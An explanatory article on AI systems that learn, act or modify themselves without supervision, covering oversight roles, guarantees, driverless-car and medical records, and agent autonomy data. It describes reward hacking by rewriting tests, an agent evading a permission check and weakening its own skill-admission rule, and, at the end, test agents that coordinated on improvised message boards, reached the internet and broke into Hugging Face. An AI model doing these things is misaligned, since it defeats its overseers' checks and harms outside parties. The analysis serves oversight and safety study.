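# AI systems that act, learn and improve themselves without human supervision, and what can be guaranteed about them

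## Three meanings of "without human supervision"

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can work without human supervision in three senses. It may have learned from data that nobody labelled, it may act while nobody checks what it does, or it may change itself without anyone approving the change. People confuse these senses partly because "supervised" has long had a technical meaning in machine learning, where it refers to labels on the data and not to anyone watching the system.

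The phrase "human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that it describes both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory overrule an automated hiring recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also applies the phrase both to people who label data and to people who authorise consequential actions. Anyone who reads that an AI "runs unsupervised" has to find out which meaning the writer intends.

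### Learning without labels

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The types of learning differ in what guides this adjustment.

Supervised learning uses labels, which are the correct answers that people attach to training examples. From thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "dog", a model learns to sort new ones. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For example, a clustering program can sort a shop's customers into groups with similar habits from their purchase records. Self-supervised learning is a kind of unsupervised learning in which the correct answers come from the data itself. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and the word that actually follows shows how far off the prediction was. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial from a numerical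 reward. A chess program plays many games, receives one point for a win and none for a loss, and becomes more likely to play the moves that led to wins.

The borders between these types of learning are blurry. Some researchers treat self-supervised learning as a separate category, and many methods mix a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, usually goes through several types in turn. It first learns to predict text in pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power. Post-training then refines its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on people's ratings of the model's answers from rewards based on criteria that a machine can verify, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. A checker is an automatic procedure,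 outside the model, that verifies such criteria. Game rules and software tests can also serve as checkers. So the statement that a chatbot "learned unsupervised" usually describes only one stage of its training.

Even in that one stage, "unsupervised" means only that people don't label the data, and they still make many other decisions. For the customer-grouping program, people chose purchase records over postcodes or browsing histories, decided what "similar" would mean and, with many common algorithms, set the number of groups. For a language model, the developers pick and filter the text, set next-word prediction as the objective, fix the architecture (the arrangement and size of the network) and decide when to stop training. All of these choices shape what the model learns.

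A reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Let V(x, y) be how well a response y to a task x does what the developers want, and R(x, y) the score that training uses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference V − R the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising R without doing what the developers built R to measure. For example, a coding model that earns its reward when a program passes its tests can rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program.

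Some stricter definitions, such as the one in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), require V to fall while R rises. Read literally, that definition would exclude a model that rewrites the tests and leaves the program as broken as before, since V has not changed. That seems too lenient, and the looser definition is better for systems that run without a human reader.

Replacing human raters with a checker does not close the gap between score and quality. Wang and colleagues observe that a checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. They link the problem to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score tends to go with real quality. Under strong optimisation, the model drifts towards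 unusual outputs for which the score is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

### Acting with nobody watching

Baum and Laux classify a person's role in a running system by what would happen if that person did nothing. If the system would produce no output, the person is a gate, and each action waits for their approval. If the system would go ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered the action, the person is a switch. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" only one step below a computer that allows a short time for a veto, but that step reverses the default, so the computer acts when the person doesn't respond.

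A system operates unattended when no person approves its actions or watches them as they happen. People may still read the logs the next morning or set limits beforehand on what the system can do. Baum and Laux count both as forms of human correction, which is reasonable because both shape later behaviour, but neither lets a person halt an action under way. A system is attended if a person can step in before an action takes effect, however long that takes. For example, it is attended if a clerk reviews a week's decisions in one batch before any of them goes out.

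One machine can fall under several headings at once, so it is safer to call individual actions unattended than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. The braking is unattended, although somebody may have set its sensitivity in advance.

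A person may also approve actions at a gate without really checking them. When an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools or machines to reach a goal) asks permission at every step, the result can be what Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect this with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as automation does more, its operator becomes less practised, less aware and less ready to take over when it fails. The gate-and-switch test shows where a person stands in the chain of causes but, as Baum and Laux themselves stress, not whether that person has the knowledge, time and authority to catch an error.

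"Autonomous" is a looser term than "unattended". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that the term has no settled meaning and that writers routinely conflate the classes of weapon it covers. For software agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Even at the highest level of autonomy, the user may still be watching. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable system can be closely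 supervised while a crude one runs alone.

How a system learned and who watches it vary independently, and all four combinations are easy to find.

| | A person approves or watches | Nobody approves or watches |
|---|---|---|
| Learned partly from labels | A program flags likely abnormalities on mammograms; a radiologist decides on follow-up tests | A driverless car that learned partly from labelled images runs with nobody aboard |
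| Learned without labels | A customer-grouping program prints a report; a manager reads it and decides what to do | An anomaly detector that learned from raw network traffic cuts off suspicious connections overnight |

The driverless car belongs in the right-hand column only while no remote employee is watching it drive. The mammogram program could move there without retraining if a hospital let it send appointment letters by itself. The table's left-hand labels would stay the same, but the consequences of an error would change. A theorem about how well a program learns from unlabelled data has no bearing on whether anybody could have stopped that error.

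### Changing with nobody's approval

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, code, memory or tools. One common method is self-training, in which a model trains on its own outputs or its own judgements of them. "Self-improvement" is used more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the term applied to programs that revise an answer before giving it, training on self-generated data, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research.

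*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improvement into three kinds by how far a change reaches. Local improvement stays within one task, persistent system adaptation lasts into later tasks, and recursive development alters the procedure that generates, evaluates or accepts later changes.

The paper's running example is a coding agent that gets past an obstacle by evading a permission check. If the agent finishes the task and retains nothing, the fault is confined to that task. If it stores the trick as a reusable skill and scores well with it, the trick returns in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn it. If the agent revises its rule for admitting new skills so that the rule skips the security check, many later skills can be admitted without that check.

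In their formal description, the system at round t has a state S(t), made up of its hardware, its weights, and its stored memory, skills, tools and workflows. An updater proposes changes, an evaluator guides the choice of one, and the chosen change turns S(t) into S(t+1). Persistent adaptation changes the state but can leave the updater and evaluator as they were, while recursive development also changes the updater or the evaluator. An accepted change need not make the system either more capable or safer.

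Reach is a poor measure of supervision, so Gong and colleagues use a separate dimension, loop closure, which is how much of the work of setting tasks, obtaining feedback, choosing updates and committing them the system does without outside intervention. The gate-and-switch test also applies to changes. An agent might propose a far-reaching change, such as a new version of its own update procedure, but face a gate because an engineer has to accept it. Another might only add notes to its memory, but do so all night with nobody reading them.

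Recursive self-improvement is narrower than recursive development because the system must also improve the procedure that produces its later improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call that procedure the Improver and warn against inferring its progress from the agent's. A fixed update strategy can produce a series of better agents, so rising test scores do not establish that the Improver has changed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar test, which is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. Several systems that rewrite their own code may fail this test, since a fixed routine still proposes and scores the rewrites.

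At the other extreme, a system can modify itself without improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale by Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level includes polymorphic viruses, which rewrite their code without getting better at what they do. Systems that improve within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, rank above them, followed by systems that improve their capacity to improve.

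In the full case, an AI builds its own successor without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that capable machines could help design more capable ones. In its account, the loop can run through many agents, human staff, automatic evaluators and data centres, rather than a single program editing itself. It reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI doing much of this work under limited human direction, and asks anyone using the phrase to specify how much people do and where. This is sensible, because "limited" could describe a laboratory where engineers approve every training run or one where they only fund the work.

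### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that holds whenever stated assumptions hold. It consists of the claim, the assumptions, and the scope, which is the system and conditions it covers. "This car is safe" is a vague claim with no stated assumptions or scope. "This version of the software, on dry roads in this city, causes an injury less than once in ten million miles, provided traffic behaves as it did last year" has all three parts, and someone could check it.

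*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a more formal approach with three parts: a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects mathematically and so states the claim to be verified; a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings and contains most of the assumptions; and a verifier, which produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

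The strongest support a verifier can offer is a proof that covers every permitted input. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It lists AI-written code and containment measures among the things researchers might verify this way, but acknowledges that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the proof models the world. If the model assumes that pedestrians never run, the proof is still mathematically valid when one does, but it no longer guarantees how the system will behave.

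A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee, only that the probability of failure is below some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, so one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is quite uncertain, because if failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing a million miles without one. At the customary 95% confidence level, a million miles without failure supports an upper bound of only about three failures per million miles. The bound also no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

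The assumption that errors are independent deserves particular suspicion. If two obstacle detectors each miss one object in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object one time in a million. But if fog makes both fail, that rate can be close to one in a thousand.

By itself, a test result shows what happened under conditions the tester chose. Tests are good at finding faults but poor at showing that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also say a system might detect features unique to the test environment and behave differently there.

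A track record reports what happened in actual use rather than in artificial conditions, but it adds the assumptions that somebody noticed and counted the failures and that next year will resemble last year. The strongest kind of support depends on the system and its setting, and it is not always proof. For a delivery robot on a familiar street, ten years of honest records may provide stronger support than a theorem about an idealised street. Developers can also combine several kinds of support in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

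Scope is the biggest problem when a system modifies itself, because a test, record or proof applies to one version and self-modification replaces that version. Gong and colleagues note that safety tests designed for one updater may no longer cover the changes its successor proposes. A guarantee for such a system must either be renewed at every change or cover the procedure that makes the changes, including any changes to that procedure.

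## Records of AI systems that run with nobody watching

AI systems already drive taxis, screen patients and place trades without a person approving or watching each action. These uses differ in who could still step in, and even more in how much outsiders can find out about failures.

| Domain | What runs unattended | Who can still intervene | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel | Remote staff, when the car requests help; passengers, who can ask it to pull over | Crash reports for US companies; a crash rate only for Waymo |
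| Medical screening | Reading photographs of the retina and issuing a result | The patient's doctor, after the result | Accuracy in clinical trials |
| Prescribing | Renewing some routine prescriptions in Utah, after physicians have reviewed a first batch | Physicians, in cases the program refers to them; pharmacists | Agreement between the program and physicians |
| Planetary rovers | Steering around rocks during a drive | Nobody during the drive, because signals take minutes to arrive | Distance driven autonomously; mission reports |
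| Trading | Placing and cancelling orders within fractions of a second | The firm's staff and the exchange, usually after the first trades | Large failures; no public failure rate |
| Weapons | Some defensive guns, in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | An operator who can switch the gun off, if there is time | Isolated accidents; no public failure rate |
| Software agents | Editing code, running programs, sending messages | Users who happen to be watching | Usage statistics and incident reports; no public failure rate |

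A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Trading firms may know both numbers for their own programs, but they have good commercial reasons to keep them private. Armed forces seldom publish how often an automatic gun fired, let alone how often it fired at the wrong object. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many tasks software agents attempted, and often nobody has checked which ones went wrong.

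Even a very complete record may not contain a failure rate. NASA knows almost everything its Perseverance rover has done on Mars. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that automatic navigation assessed the route for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. That figure measures how much NASA relies on the system, not how often it fails. It also comes from one vehicle on terrain that engineers chose carefully, so it's a poor guide to how another rover would perform elsewhere.

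### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes far more data than its American rivals. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
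|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, which implies about three crashes against a predicted 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, because even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three, about 8.8, is roughly 85% below the benchmark.

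The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

The human benchmark uses police-recorded crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Dense districts have more crashes, so it weights the human rate by where its own cars drive in each city. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people nationwide fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. It does not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

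Waymo would still have an advantage without the correction for unreported crashes, but a smaller one. If Waymo makes that correction by dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and using it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

The choice of unit can distort the comparison more. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Their rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless taxi usually collides with a car outside its own fleet, so the fleet's records show one crashed vehicle for each crash. Comparing the fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

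Waymo produces these figures itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, analyzed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a typical driver would have reported to the police. They concluded that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate.

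The same study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. It found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two analyses aren't fully independent, since both depend on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage it volunteered. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that regulators can investigate discrepancies. Waymo's method has passed peer review, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

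IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. A company with few reported crashes may be very safe or may have driven very little.

Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk, exhausted and distracted people. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The study shows that Waymo's cars are not just safer than old cars, but it doesn't show whether they are safer than a careful, sober driver.

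A driverless taxi also often travels empty, so it carries fewer people who could be injured. Waymo replies that its counts include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Its advantage over human drivers is about the same for airbag deployments as for injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of it. The time of day is harder to correct for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot compare its cars with human drivers at the same hours.

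### Remote help for driverless cars

Whether Waymo's cars run unattended depends partly on what its remote staff do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they don't drive or continuously monitor the cars. They answer questions that a car sends, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles a week.

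Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, the fleet drives for about 200,000 hours a week, so staff who each dealt with one car at a time could attend to at most about 6% of the driving. They couldn't supervise every car constantly, but they could still help often, because in principle they could give more than four million ten-second answers a week, or about one for every mile driven.

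Only the companies know how often their staff intervene. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and all seven refused to say. Tesla did disclose that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which gives them much more control than offering advice.

All seven also assured the senator's office that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent its remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals. An agent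 in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The remote agent was acting as a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, because the car waited for an answer. The agent's wrong answer then overrode the software's own caution. Waymo's crash rates therefore reflect cars and remote staff working together, and the existing rates may no longer apply if the company changes the number of cars per agent as it grows.

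### How many miles are enough

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Fatal crashes are rare, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little about the risk.

Suppose fatal failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance is 5%, so e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

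In 2023, American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death, the point at which 3/n, where n is the number of miles driven, falls below 1.26 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. They used an older rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

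Waymo's 271.3 million miles now exceed the required 238 million, but they don't prove that it causes fewer deaths, because that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was plainly not to blame, but a count that ignores fault has to include that crash. One death raises the required distance to about 376 million miles, and two raise it to about 500 million.

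The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles involved in crashes. A proper comparison would use a rate for the same streets, measured in the same unit.

Measuring a rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. With k events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that margin. Far fewer miles are enough for injuries, because they are more common and Waymo's advantage is so large. The injury record is therefore convincing, but the question about deaths is still open.

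### Medical screening and prescribing

In a trial of a medical program, experts can check every answer, which isn't possible for driving on the road. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a doctor interpreting the photographs, the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year.

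*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten clinics on 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The clinics' own staff operated the camera after brief training. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded without relying on the system's result. The researchers could compare the system's result with the centre's grading for 819 patients.

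The program detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly reported no disease in 90.7% of patients who didn't (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target.

The chance that a result is correct also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have it. The program will catch about 87 of them and miss 13, and it will also refer about 84 healthy people. About half the patients it refers will have the disease, compared with fewer than 2% of those it clears. These error rates are reasonable for a screening test if patients return the next year, since a later test may find what an earlier one missed. The program gives less protection at clinics where few patients return.

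The trial's findings apply to this program, used with this camera, on adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis. They don't cover other eye diseases or show that patients keep their sight, which depends on whether they see the specialist and receive treatment.

Utah has gone further by letting a program act on its decision. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The software looks up the patient's existing prescription and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy, unless the answers raise a concern, in which case it refers the patient to a physician.

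Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go out. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class by itself. Each class reaches that stage separately, so the January launch did not make all the prescribing unattended at once.

If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 3/250, or 1.2%. That rate would still allow 1,200 serious errors over 100,000 renewals, so 250 checks can only rule out a program that makes mistakes fairly often. The real number may be far lower, and renewing a drug that a patient already takes is safer than starting a new one.

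Before the launch, Doctronic also reported that its software's treatment plans agreed with physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement is a weaker measure than the eye trial's, because a physician's plan can be wrong too. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions.

The two systems have permission from different authorities. The FDA authorises medical devices for the whole country after reviewing evidence such as the eye trial. States decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs, and a Utah law lets the state's AI office relax such rules for a supervised experiment. That waiver applies only in Utah and cannot override federal law.

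### Software agents

The best public evidence on software agents concerns how much freedom people give them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in 2026. The paper draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

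A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or more, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The length of these longest turns fell somewhat afterwards, as the number of users doubled.

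By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. When Anthropic's own staff wrote code with Claude, they interrupted or corrected it 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December.

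Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but an interruption only proves that somebody was watching during that turn. In the other 91% of turns, an experienced user may have followed and approved of every step, or may have been away. Anywhere from none to all of those turns could have been unattended.

The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses bring a person back in only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

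The sample of tool calls covers a wider range of work, although nearly half of it was software engineering. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. A person seemed to be involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

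Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. In checks on internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest actions also seem to have been security tests rather than real work.

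At a rate of 0.8%, a task of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly. In reality they cluster, so an agent that answers customers may send hundreds of emails in a day while a coding agent does nothing irreversible. Reversibility also matters less when nobody is watching, because a user can restore a deleted file from a backup only after noticing that it is gone.

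These numbers don't measure how often agents make errors. Agents have broken into outside systems, and such an event would barely change an average over a million mostly harmless calls. The study also covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026. Use has been growing quickly, and a later analysis by Anthropic, with data up to April 2026, put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user.

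### How updates weaken a track record

Every record described here comes from particular versions of a system in particular places. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, because dividing them up would leave too few miles for each. Waymo points out that researchers routinely pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it doesn't establish that the current release is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release for that.

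Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, driverless or supervised, by July 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, their software had a fault from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. Cars with this fault could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was still out. The dates suggest that an update introduced the fault.

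*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the violations happened because the software is meant to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While the car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move. Nobody reported a collision, so the violations do not appear in the crash rates.

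A record can establish little about one version, as a rough calculation shows. The affected releases were in use for 11 weeks, and NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or about 22 million in total. Even if nobody died in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of nearly 14 deaths per 100 million miles, about eleven times the national rate. Miles driven on earlier versions are relevant only to the extent that the new software behaves like the old.

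Waymo had installed the repair, which was also an update, by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A record from one setting can also fail to hold in another. All of Waymo's published miles come from five metropolitan areas, but the company operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The crash comparison covers only surface streets, and Waymo has had repeated trouble on freeways. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones, the company updated its whole driverless fleet by 29 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*.

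After the update, Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November California barred them from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, the second time that year it had halted freeway trips in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its recall covered 4,488 vehicles. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. They don't contradict the cars' good record on city streets, but that record gave no assurance about how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

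A faulty software update ruined the American automated trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. In the last days of July, the firm installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The new software reused a signal that, on the eighth server, started an abandoned program that had been inactive for years. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's system made about four million trades in 45 minutes on 1 August, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

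Developers can limit this weakness by controlling what changes. The evidence for a fixed program, such as the eye-screening device, remains valid as long as the camera and patients stay similar. For medical software that changes, the FDA can approve a plan that specifies which changes the manufacturer will make and which tests each must pass. The original trial then still supports the parts that stay the same, and new tests cover the rest. An agent that adds to its own memory or rewrites its own tools can change between tasks, so its developer would have to run such tests automatically or rely on evidence about an earlier version.

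## Incident reports on AI agents that acted unchecked

Nobody publishes a failure rate for software agents, but in 2026 two AI companies and a British government institute published detailed accounts of agents that had done things no one asked for. Most of these agents were taking security tests. The accounts are most useful for what they show about supervision, including who could have seen the agents' activity, who did, and how long that took.

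### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into part of its systems without any person directing them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to customers, accounted for a smaller part.

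The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. It had switched off the filters that restrict its public models to measure the agents' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

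The incident began in training and reached Hugging Face during a test. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI later tested a model it had trained in this period. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published with its summary.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
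|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training runs | An internal team saw examples of both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service during a test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
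| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated an alert on 19 July, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

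Published dates for the break-in differ because they refer to different steps. Fortune (2026) put the hack on 9 July, and Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions starting that day. According to OpenAI, the agents were already looking for material on Hugging Face's site by then but did not start compromising its internal systems until 11 July.

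Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeats a Reuters report that the company was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face described it publicly. OpenAI's own chronology supports this, and on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data was affected. But some OpenAI staff knew from late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, about eight weeks before anyone connected the company to the break-in.

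Staff missed several chances to act on what they saw. In June, the on-call staff traced the activity to a test and let it run, although they could have stopped it, which made them a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how significant the message board was.

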